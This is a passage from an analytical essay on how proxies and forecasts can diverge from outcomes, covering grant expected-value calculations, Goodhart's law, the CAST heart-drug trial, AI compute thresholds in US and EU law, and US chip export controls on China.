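| The tool is ready at the right time | 0.5 |
| Companies install it and act on its alerts | 0.4 |
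| Nobody else would have supplied a similar tool anyway | 0.5 |

The product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. For simplicity, suppose that the tool is worth a fixed amount *V* if everything goes right and nothing otherwise. Its fit is then just the chance that it delivers the benefit if the trend occurs, and

expected benefit = *p* × *f* × *V*

where *p* is the chance that agents spread and *f* is the fit. If *p* is 50%, the expected benefit is 0.03*V*. If better forecasting convinces the foundation that *p* is 90%, the expected benefit rises to 0.054*V*, which is 1.8 times as much. If the foundation instead leaves *p* at 50% and raises the fit to 0.3, the expected benefit is 0.15*V*, or five times as much.

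A project would have a fit of 0.3 if it had the same chances of suiting the form the agents take and of not being done anyway, but worked at any date and needed nobody else to act. Such a project might be hard to find, but the comparison shows how little the foundation can gain from becoming surer about the trend. If it starts out 50% confident, becoming certain can at most double the expected benefit. Forecasting can do more if it also reveals what form the agents will take or when they will arrive, because that improves the fit too.

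A low fit doesn't rule a grant out. If *V* is $100 million and the grant costs $1 million, even a fit of 0.06 gives an expected benefit of $3 million at 50% confidence that agents will spread. But that calculation ignores possible harm. Suppose that, if agents spread, there is also a 10% chance that the tool encourages careless use and causes harm worth half of *V*. Subtracting this expected harm of 0.05*V* from the 0.06*V* benefit leaves 0.01*V*, so the grant's expected benefit falls to $500,000, less than its cost. If the chance of harm were 15%, the grant would do more harm than good on average, and greater confidence that agents will spread would strengthen the case against it.

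### Does multiplying guesses give an answer that is too low?

In the best-known objection to this kind of calculation, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave each a 50% chance, which made his overall chance about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

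Yudkowsky describes three errors that push the product of the stages' probabilities too low. People often estimate each stage on its own, when they should assume every earlier stage has succeeded and ask what else would then be true. They forget that there may be more than one route to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities such as 90% because they feel overconfident, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

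All three could affect the foundation's estimate. Perhaps it based the 0.4 chance that companies act on how companies behave today. In a world where agents have spread in a recordable form and the tool is ready on time, companies may have had some frightening accidents and be eager for help. If the chance is really 0.7, the fit is 0.105. There may also be another route to adoption, such as insurers requiring the tool where managers don't choose it. Small errors also compound. If each of the four chances should be 0.1 higher, the product is 0.126, more than twice the original.

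Correct conditioning can also lower the fit. If companies are desperate for a monitoring tool, someone is more likely to sell them one without the foundation's help. The chance that nobody else would have supplied it might then be 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the fit would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.05. This is close to the original 0.06, even though two of the four numbers have changed a lot. Conditions that make an intervention likely to succeed often also make it likely that somebody else would have done it.

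Yudkowsky's most scornful example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agreed that Yudkowsky had described a way to ruin a forecast. But Kaufman's estimate had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and it left out alternative routes because none seemed likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post added that the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Another commenter partly defended Yudkowsky, arguing that Kaufman had used about 30 probabilities and that it is very hard to imagine properly, at each step, how surprising a world you would already be in.

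Funders can also err in the other direction, by refusing to break a plan into steps. They may then never notice that a company has to read the alerts for the plan to work. Charity Entrepreneurship finds that plans which jump from publishing research to saving lives look much less likely to work once someone writes out the steps between.

The objection is strongest against a long list of steps with middling probabilities, especially one chosen by a sceptic, and weaker against four broad conditions that each depend on the ones before. It also matters less when a funder compares two projects using the same list, because a similar bias in both estimates partly cancels out. Still, 0.06 is a rough estimate, and the foundation would be wise to check it against the outcomes of similar projects.

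### Useful work with little fit, and good fit with no use

Some work is useful whether or not the trend occurs. Suppose the foundation could instead spend its $1 million on repairing security flaws in widely used free software. The repairs might be worth $3 million if agents spread, since attackers will use agents too, and $2 million if they don't. The expected benefit is $2.5 million at 50% confidence that agents will spread and $2.9 million, only 16% more, at 90%. Although the repairs have little fit with the trend, their basis risk is also low, much as a farmer with good irrigation needn't worry whether a rainfall index matches the harvest.

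Low fit is therefore not a flaw in itself. If we ignore any harm it might cause, the monitoring tool is worth $6 million times the chance that agents spread, so it is worth more than the repairs only if that chance is above 40%. A funder who is unsure about AI's trajectory has a good reason to choose the repairs. But if agents do spread, that won't show that the repair grant was a good bet on them, because most of its benefit would have come even if they hadn't.

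An investment can also follow the trend in AI perfectly without changing its outcome. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answers that the investment advice he has received from them was mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia shares, and that it paid off well. Those shares may rise with AI spending, but an ordinary investor who buys a few doesn't make AI safer or more dangerous. The purchase does good only if the investor later spends the profit on something useful.

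A grant can also rest on a correct forecast and still add little. Suppose ten organisations already publish good statistics on AI agents and a foundation funds an eleventh. Its readership grows as agents spread, and everything it publishes is accurate, but readers would have found the same numbers elsewhere. The estimate of fit therefore has to include the chance that nobody else would have done the work. An airline doesn't need this factor, because its futures pay out whether or not other airlines also bought some. A free tool benefits everyone regardless of who builds it, so the foundation's grant adds little if somebody else would have built it.

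### Where the analogy breaks down

A futures contract settles on a known date at a public price, so the airline can see exactly how much it gained or lost. A grant has no settlement date, and no market prices the harm it prevented. Charity Entrepreneurship points out that a badly run business soon loses revenue and closes, while an ineffective charity can carry on for years. The foundation's tool could win awards and attract thousands of users without anyone finding out whether it had stopped a serious accident.

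Funders also have very few repeated cases to learn from. Studies of index insurance could compare the index with actual losses many times, but AI agents will spread through the economy only once. The hedging formulas use a correlation calculated from data, but funders usually have to judge how well a grant fits, and two sensible people can disagree about that by a factor of five. *NatPar*'s advice to study the whole distribution of the gap is still useful, but funders will mostly have to apply it to imagined scenarios.

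A large funder or an AI company can change the course of AI, and many want to, whereas an airline is too small to change the price of oil. Their influence makes it harder to tell whether the macro belief was right. Suppose a funder expects agents to cause serious accidents and pays for a campaign that persuades companies to hold them back. If the campaign prevents the accidents, the forecast will look wrong.

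Finally, hedgers and donors want different things. The airline buys futures contracts to make its costs more predictable, and accepts a slightly higher average cost in return. A donor who bets on a trend usually wants to do as much good as possible on average, even if the result is less predictable. The foundation's tool does nothing in most scenarios and a lot of good in a few, so it can be a good grant even though it might be a poor hedge by the airline's standard.

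### How Goodhart's law differs

Basis risk can look much like Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, from 1975, was that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them to control something. Basis risk can occur without such pressure. For example, rainfall at a weather station matches harvests badly even though farmers can't control it.

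*Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the theory of AI agents, takes from the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant a list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law:

- *Regressional*: the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for the proxy also selects for luck and error. A basketball team that picks players only by height will miss better, shorter players.
- *Extremal*: the correlation holds in the normal range but breaks down at extreme values.
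- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal.
- *Adversarial*: people with other aims learn to manipulate the proxy.

The regressional mechanism is closest to basis risk, because both problems come from an imperfect correlation. The other mechanisms are harder to spot in advance, because a proxy can track the goal closely in past data but stop doing so once someone starts optimising for the proxy.

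How much damage the pushing does depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes. Let *G* be the goal, *M* the proxy and ξ the error, so that *M* = *G* + ξ. Pushing on the proxy then means choosing only cases where *M* is above some cut-off, and raising the cut-off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further pushing is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign form:

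| Form | As the cut-off on the proxy rises |
|---|---|
| Benign | The proxy says less and less about differences among the selected cases, but the goal keeps rising |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average goal falls towards its minimum |

If the goal and the error are unrelated, both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error, a stricter cut-off still improves the goal on average. For example, if the goal's variance is twice the error's, raising an already high cut-off by three points raises the average goal by about two points, and the other third of the increase is error.

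The result is worse when the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The highest scores then come mostly from errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which applies this reasoning to the training of general-purpose AI, finds that the outcome goes from benign to weak to strong as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

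The link between the error and the goal matters too. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. At one setting of their model, doubling the cut-off reduces the average goal to a quarter of its previous value. Lighter tails make the goal fall faster in this example, so a funder can't judge the danger just from how often the proxy is wildly wrong.

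Suppose a foundation scores grant applications and funds the one with the highest score. If there are only ten, the winner is probably quite good even if the scoring is rough. But a badly overrated application is more likely to win if there are 10,000 and the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, even if nobody cheats. If applicants then learn what the scorers like, scores may no longer track good work, and the foundation's past records won't show the change.

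### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

The proxy problem is well documented in medicine. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure that researchers can obtain quickly, such as cholesterol, and use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. The most famous failure of a surrogate endpoint involved drugs for people who had survived a heart attack.

By the 1980s doctors knew that survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing them would prevent sudden death. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, and included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, cover 1,498 people, whom the trial followed for ten months on average:

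| | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| **All deaths** | **63** | **26** |

NEJM Journal Watch reported that the investigators stopped these two arms of the trial because too many treated patients were dying. About 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. In *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, Michael Lauer (2018) compares hearing the first results to hearing that President Kennedy had been shot. When the researchers published the final figures, they still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

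Extra beats did correlate with death, and the drugs did suppress the beats. The mistake was to assume that a treatment that improved the proxy would also improve survival. Doctors made a similar mistake with hormone therapy after menopause. It lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that the therapy caused more cardiac events.

A farmer who buys rainfall insurance only needs rainfall and harvests to move together, because the farmer isn't trying to change the rain. A doctor who treats a proxy also needs the treatment's effect on the proxy to predict its effect on the patient. This distinction overlaps with the causal form of Goodhart's law. Many funders and legislators are in the doctor's position because they try to reduce a danger by changing something correlated with it, and even a correlation near 1 would not show whether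 that will work.

People can also go wrong by applying CAST's result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent medical review, accepts the warning against giving flecainide to heart attack survivors with weakened hearts. But it argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to many other heart conditions, although the trial had enrolled only people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. The trial gave strong evidence about two drugs in one group of patients, but much weaker evidence about whether suppressing extra beats would be dangerous with a different drug or in different people.

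## Rules tied to computing power, when the measure drifts from the danger

Legislators can't measure how dangerous a future AI model will be, so many have regulated computing power, which they can measure. They correctly believed that developers who use more of it generally get more capable models. This belief led to two kinds of rule. A *compute threshold* places duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A *chip export control* is meant to stop another country from getting the computing power.

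A computing threshold only has to rise and fall with the danger, just as the rainfall index in crop insurance only has to rise and fall with harvests. An export control is more like the heart drugs in the CAST trial, which were meant to prevent deaths by suppressing irregular heartbeats, because officials restrict computing power and need the danger to fall as a result.

### What a threshold counts

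Developers can estimate a model's training compute, *C*, before they start:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100, then a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. They put the cost of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million and of 10²⁶ at about $70 million.

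| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶, if training also cost over $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
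| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The executive order required companies above its threshold to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large. The EU Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to inspect models, restrict access to them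 and fine developers up to 3% of their turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California's SB 1047 would have made developers test for catastrophic risks. It would also have made data centres check the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, as Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it targeted. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but requires less of developers. Illinois has since passed a similar law. California, Illinois and New York all rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*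 (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains.

### How ability rises below the threshold

Training compute measures risk only indirectly. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations from training compute to how well a model predicts text, then to capability, and then to risk. Suppose each correlation is 0.8 and each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8³, or about 0.51. By the hedging formula, 86% of the standard deviation in risk would remain after accounting for training compute.

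These correlations can also change after legislators set a threshold. Better algorithms are the steadiest cause. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-modelling performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a developer in late 2026 could match a model that took 10²⁵ operations in late 2023 with about 4 × 10²³. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the developer might need anywhere from about a sixth of the original compute to less than a hundredth.

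In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) found the same pattern on a public leaderboard of open models. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. She also noted that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. Better data and training methods made up for the difference in size.

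*Distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, reduces the computing power needed for a given ability more suddenly. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. With reinforcement learning, in which the model practises problems and gets rewards for correct answers, the model scored 47% on a mathematics competition. With training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it scored 72.6%.

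Extra training of this kind, called fine-tuning, typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The EU generally treats a modified model as a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company that fine-tunes someone else's model will therefore usually stay far below the threshold for taking on a developer's duties.

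*Inference compute* is the computation a trained model uses while it answers or acts, and training thresholds don't include it. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model, o1, averaged 74% on a mathematics competition where its earlier model GPT-4o scored 12%. The extra training for the first reasoning models probably added only about 1% to their training compute. Most of the improvement came from letting them think for longer. On tests like this one, using a hundred times more inference compute often raises a model's score from about 20% to about 80%.

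Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations might then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. The EU tries to account for some of these improvements by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data towards its threshold. But it doesn't count the extra compute used when someone lets the finished model think for longer.

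Early reasoning models stopped improving once they had thought for about as long as they ever did in training. James Tillman argues that this limit has weakened in a November 2026 essay for *ForeWord*, the newsletter of the research group Forethought. One of his examples is an experiment that trained a small model to reason for at most 24,000 tokens. With the usual method, its score on competition mathematics levelled off at about 30%. A second version regularly deleted all but the latest part of its reasoning before continuing, and its score had reached about 35% and was still rising at 128,000 tokens. Tillman thinks the leading companies achieved something similar around the end of 2025, at least in some subjects, but he has only circumstantial evidence because they don't publish how they divide their training compute.

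### A first filter

Hooker calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that nobody has justified the numbers 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. A threshold also treats two models alike if they used the same compute, even if only one had safety training. The rules often don't define what to count. For example, they did not specify how to count a system of several models working together. Companies can use these gaps to get round the rules, which Hooker treats as a case of Goodhart's law.

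Her best evidence concerns the executive order's lower threshold for biology. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it about sixfold, and several others were within a factor of ten, but none seemed clearly riskier than earlier models. The rule could also miss models with similar skills, because a developer could escape the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were also unsure about this threshold because they had found little research on how compute relates to ability in biology.

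But Heim and Koessler reject her general conclusion. They think a threshold should only be an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer study, and that evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Environmental regulators similarly measure a pollutant's concentration before ordering a full risk assessment. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can easily calculate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. It also roughly tracks cost, so small companies and universities usually fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that direct measures of ability would track risk more closely, but nobody can apply them to a model that doesn't exist yet.

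*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) agrees that laws rely on training compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify dangerous systems early. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that small models may beat some larger ones, but the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. If new dangers appear first in the most advanced models, a compute threshold will catch them early, even if a model trained with less compute can pose the same dangers a year later.

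The filter defence works better when a threshold catches a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. An evaluation can show that the caught model is harmless, and the developer loses some time and money. But nobody is obliged to evaluate the missed model, so the error may go unnoticed. Legislators can reduce this problem by giving regulators a second way to bring a model under the rules. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ because of its capabilities or impact, according to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* therefore warns that a company might not escape the Act by distilling a capable student model that falls below the threshold.

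Tillman's essay points to a weakness in the second stage. If a model keeps improving with more inference compute, evaluators who spend $10,000 on a test can't rule out capabilities that appear only at $1 million. They may be able to extrapolate from smaller tests, but most current evaluations don't do this. Inference compute can therefore undermine both the filter and the evaluations meant to make up for its crudeness.

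### Too few models or too many

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁵ operations, including many well behind the leaders. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators would have to supervise a growing number of ordinary models while more efficient ones fell below the threshold.

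Raising the compute threshold exempts some ordinary models but also some dangerous ones that need less compute, and lowering it does the reverse. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold would need updating but that the right direction wasn't obvious. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while falling costs and evidence that models of a given size are harmless are reasons to raise it.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically, for example by covering a fixed percentage of the models released each year. This would stop the number of covered models from growing much faster than the field, but it would still miss a capable model with low training compute. So she also proposes replacing compute with an index of several measures, including performance. The index would match the danger more closely, but calculating it would require testing many models.

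Regulators have so far adjusted slowly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach for now. The guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, but they allow exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify even at 10²⁴, and an unusually versatile one can qualify below 10²³.

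The Act obliges the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold when technical progress requires it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported in February that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The official text still gave 10²⁵ in late July, days before enforcement began.

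American states have moved towards regulating the developer as well as the model. The revenue test in California and New York spares small companies from the heaviest duties, even if they train a very large model. In October 2026 two New York legislators proposed a second RAISE Act, described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, including those that have not released a product. They would have to let state-licensed examiners assess their safety practices, and report how much of their AI research they have automated. The state could also limit the computing power they use.

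Spending is also an imperfect measure of danger. A $1 billion spending threshold would cover the leading American companies however they divided their money between training and inference, but it would miss a small company that distilled one of their models for a few million dollars.

### Did legislators choose badly?

Officials clearly set the thresholds because they expected, correctly, that both compute and ability would keep growing. The executive order's main threshold lay above every officially reported model, which made sense only if they expected this growth. Critics have a weaker case that legislators had a better option. Nobody has offered another measure that regulators can check before training, and the EU combined its threshold with a power to designate models by ability. Critics can fairly complain that the Commission has been slow to use its flexibility, but that doesn't show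 that the EU chose the wrong tool. The American state laws are easier to criticise because they define a frontier model by compute alone.

Policymakers foresaw some of the drift. The EU Act names "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to update its threshold, and the executive order told the Commerce Secretary to revise its conditions regularly. The growing use of computing power at inference was harder to predict in 2023. In 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1, Heim and Koessler still expected the link between training compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought that gains after training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

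Reasoning models had been on the market for a year when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not inference, and its drafters could have known that this left a gap. They did provide for changes by requiring the state's technology department to review the definitions each year from 2027. The gap may also have done little damage so far. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the most capable models, among the companies that New York's law covers. The laws are more likely to fail if a company that nobody is watching builds a dangerous model.

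### Export controls and the speed of links between chips

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 or the newer H100 to China. In October the Commerce Department followed with a general rule on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Officials wanted to slow China's military use of AI and preserve an American lead. The rule covered chips that reached two limits at once. The first was a score of 4,800 for arithmetic speed, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so it scores 4,992. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

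The limit on links between chips had a sensible purpose, which was to hamper the training of large models without cutting off ordinary customers. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave the chips waiting. Someone who plays a video game uses one chip and hardly notices.

But the rule applied only to chips that crossed both limits, so Nvidia needed to get below just one. Within about a month it had confirmed the A800, which kept the A100's computing speed but cut the speed of its links to other chips to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later did the same to the H100 and sold the result in China as the H800.

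| Chip | Arithmetic score | Links (GB per second) | Memory (TB per second) | First restricted for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | August 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 |

In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped its limit on the speed of links between chips and relied on arithmetic speed. It also added a measure of arithmetic speed per square millimetre of chip, so that companies could not avoid the rule by selling many small, powerful chips. These changes blocked exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory.

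Memory speed matters more when a model answers than when it trains. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, so its arithmetic units often wait for data. This is why the H20 is good for running a finished model, though poor for training one. The advantage was minor when chatbots gave short answers, but it became serious when reasoning models began to write thousands of tokens before each answer. The 2023 rule corrected the mistake about links just before the computation that mattered started to shift from training to inference.

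Officials then restricted memory as well, by controlling exports of high-speed memory in December 2024 and requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. In January 2025 the Biden administration had also announced its AI Diffusion Framework, which combined limits on how many chips most countries could buy with export restrictions on the most advanced closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025.

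Policy towards China then loosened. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, in return for 25%. A January 2026 rule let officials consider such sales case by case for chips with an arithmetic score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second, so this time the limits cover memory too. But the arithmetic limit is more than four times the one from 2022, which reflects a change in both what Washington wanted to prevent and how it measured chips.

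### What DeepSeek's models show

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s. By its own account this took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. It put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each chip and leaving out earlier research and failed experiments. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula for training compute gives

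6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The base model for DeepSeek's R1 was trained with about a third of the computing power set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1 then needed comparatively little extra training to perform about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. This Chinese model showed the weakness of both kinds of rule.

DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 around the H800's slow links. The model has many specialised parts, called experts, on different machines, and the engineers let each token travel to at most four machines. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. Working around the limit on links took DeepSeek some effort and computing power, but the limit did not stop it from building the model.

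DeepSeek's V3 is good evidence against the 2022 rule but much weaker evidence against the later ones. The H800 was legal to sell in China until October 2023, and chips bought before a ban keep working for years. DeepSeek's parent company had also bought about 10,000 A100s before any controls existed. A control on new sales can take two or three years to affect the models developers train, so V3 appeared too early to test the 2023 revision.

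#### Distillation across the border

Distillation is a bigger problem for the idea behind the controls, because it lets a company benefit from American chips without importing any. It can send questions to an American model over the internet and train its own model on the answers. The American developer has already paid for the computing power used to train the original model, and customs officers can't stop answers sent over the internet.

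In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors, but distillation itself is common and not illegal. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in talks that July as a standard technique.

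How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is in dispute. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American officials have a motive to stress distillation, since a large role for it would suggest that the chip controls would otherwise have worked, while Chinese developers have a motive to play it down. DeepSeek's published engineering shows that at least some of its efficiency came from its own work.

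If the American official is right, the controls protect the American lead less well than they seemed to, because that lead leaks out through every product American companies sell. Stopping the leak would require a different intervention, such as better detection of customers who collect answers in bulk.

#### Evidence that the controls still bite

Chinese developers have named chips as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote in the technical report that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power while OpenAI could devote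 large amounts to research.

These statements are more convincing than similar ones from American officials, though a company that wants to buy chips also has some reason to complain. The models' performance also supports them. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. At the end of 2026, the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, but they are still some months behind the leading closed ones.

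A steady gap fits several explanations. The controls may have held back developers who would otherwise have caught up. Or the gap may come mostly from American companies' larger budgets, and would have been much the same with free trade in chips. Smuggling makes this harder to judge. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Some Chinese progress may therefore reflect weak enforcement rather than a rule that measures the wrong thing.

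A seven-month lead could matter a great deal if AI starts to speed up its own development, because a small head start might grow. But it does little to keep a rival from gaining a particular dangerous ability, since the rival will have it the following year.

#### Which mistakes officials could have foreseen

The belief behind the controls was right, as the Chinese developers' complaints confirm. It was also part of the motive, although officials were concerned about weapons and supercomputers as well as language models. A better option than the 2022 limit on links existed, because the same department adopted one a year later. The mismatch was foreseeable because anyone who read the rule could see that a chip escaped the controls if it fell below either limit, and Nvidia's engineers acted on this within weeks. The 2022 rule on links therefore meets all four conditions and is a clear case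 of a bad choice made from a correct belief.

The 2023 revision is a milder case. Engineers already knew that memory speed limits how fast a model can generate text, so officials could have predicted that the H20 would be good at inference. They had less reason to expect that inference would soon account for so much of a model's ability. A stricter limit would also have cost American companies sales, and in 2023 the benefit looked small.

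The Commerce Department wrote its first chip rule before ChatGPT existed, when Chinese companies had few strong American chatbots to copy. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used distillation to train a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. By the time officials revised the rule that October, they could have known that a strong model's answers could cheaply replace some of the chips they were restricting.

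## Research funded for a kind of AI that arrived in another form

Chip rules apply to products that engineers can take apart and measure, but in the 2010s, people who wanted to make advanced AI safe had to study systems that nobody had built yet. They guessed correctly on one important point, that AI would become powerful and act as an agent. Holden Karnofsky, who later helped direct Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding, had instead put a lot of weight on the idea that advanced AI would be a tool that gives answers and leaves people to act on them. That idea is hard to defend now that agents can finish a week's work.

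But researchers need a more detailed guess to set an agenda. To prove a theorem about an agent or test a safeguard on one, they have to assume something about how it works inside and where its goals come from. Today's agents are language models. Developers train them to predict vast amounts of human text, adjust them with human feedback and practice tasks, and connect them to tools such as a web browser. Much of the early safety research assumed a different kind of agent.

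### A theory of ideal agents

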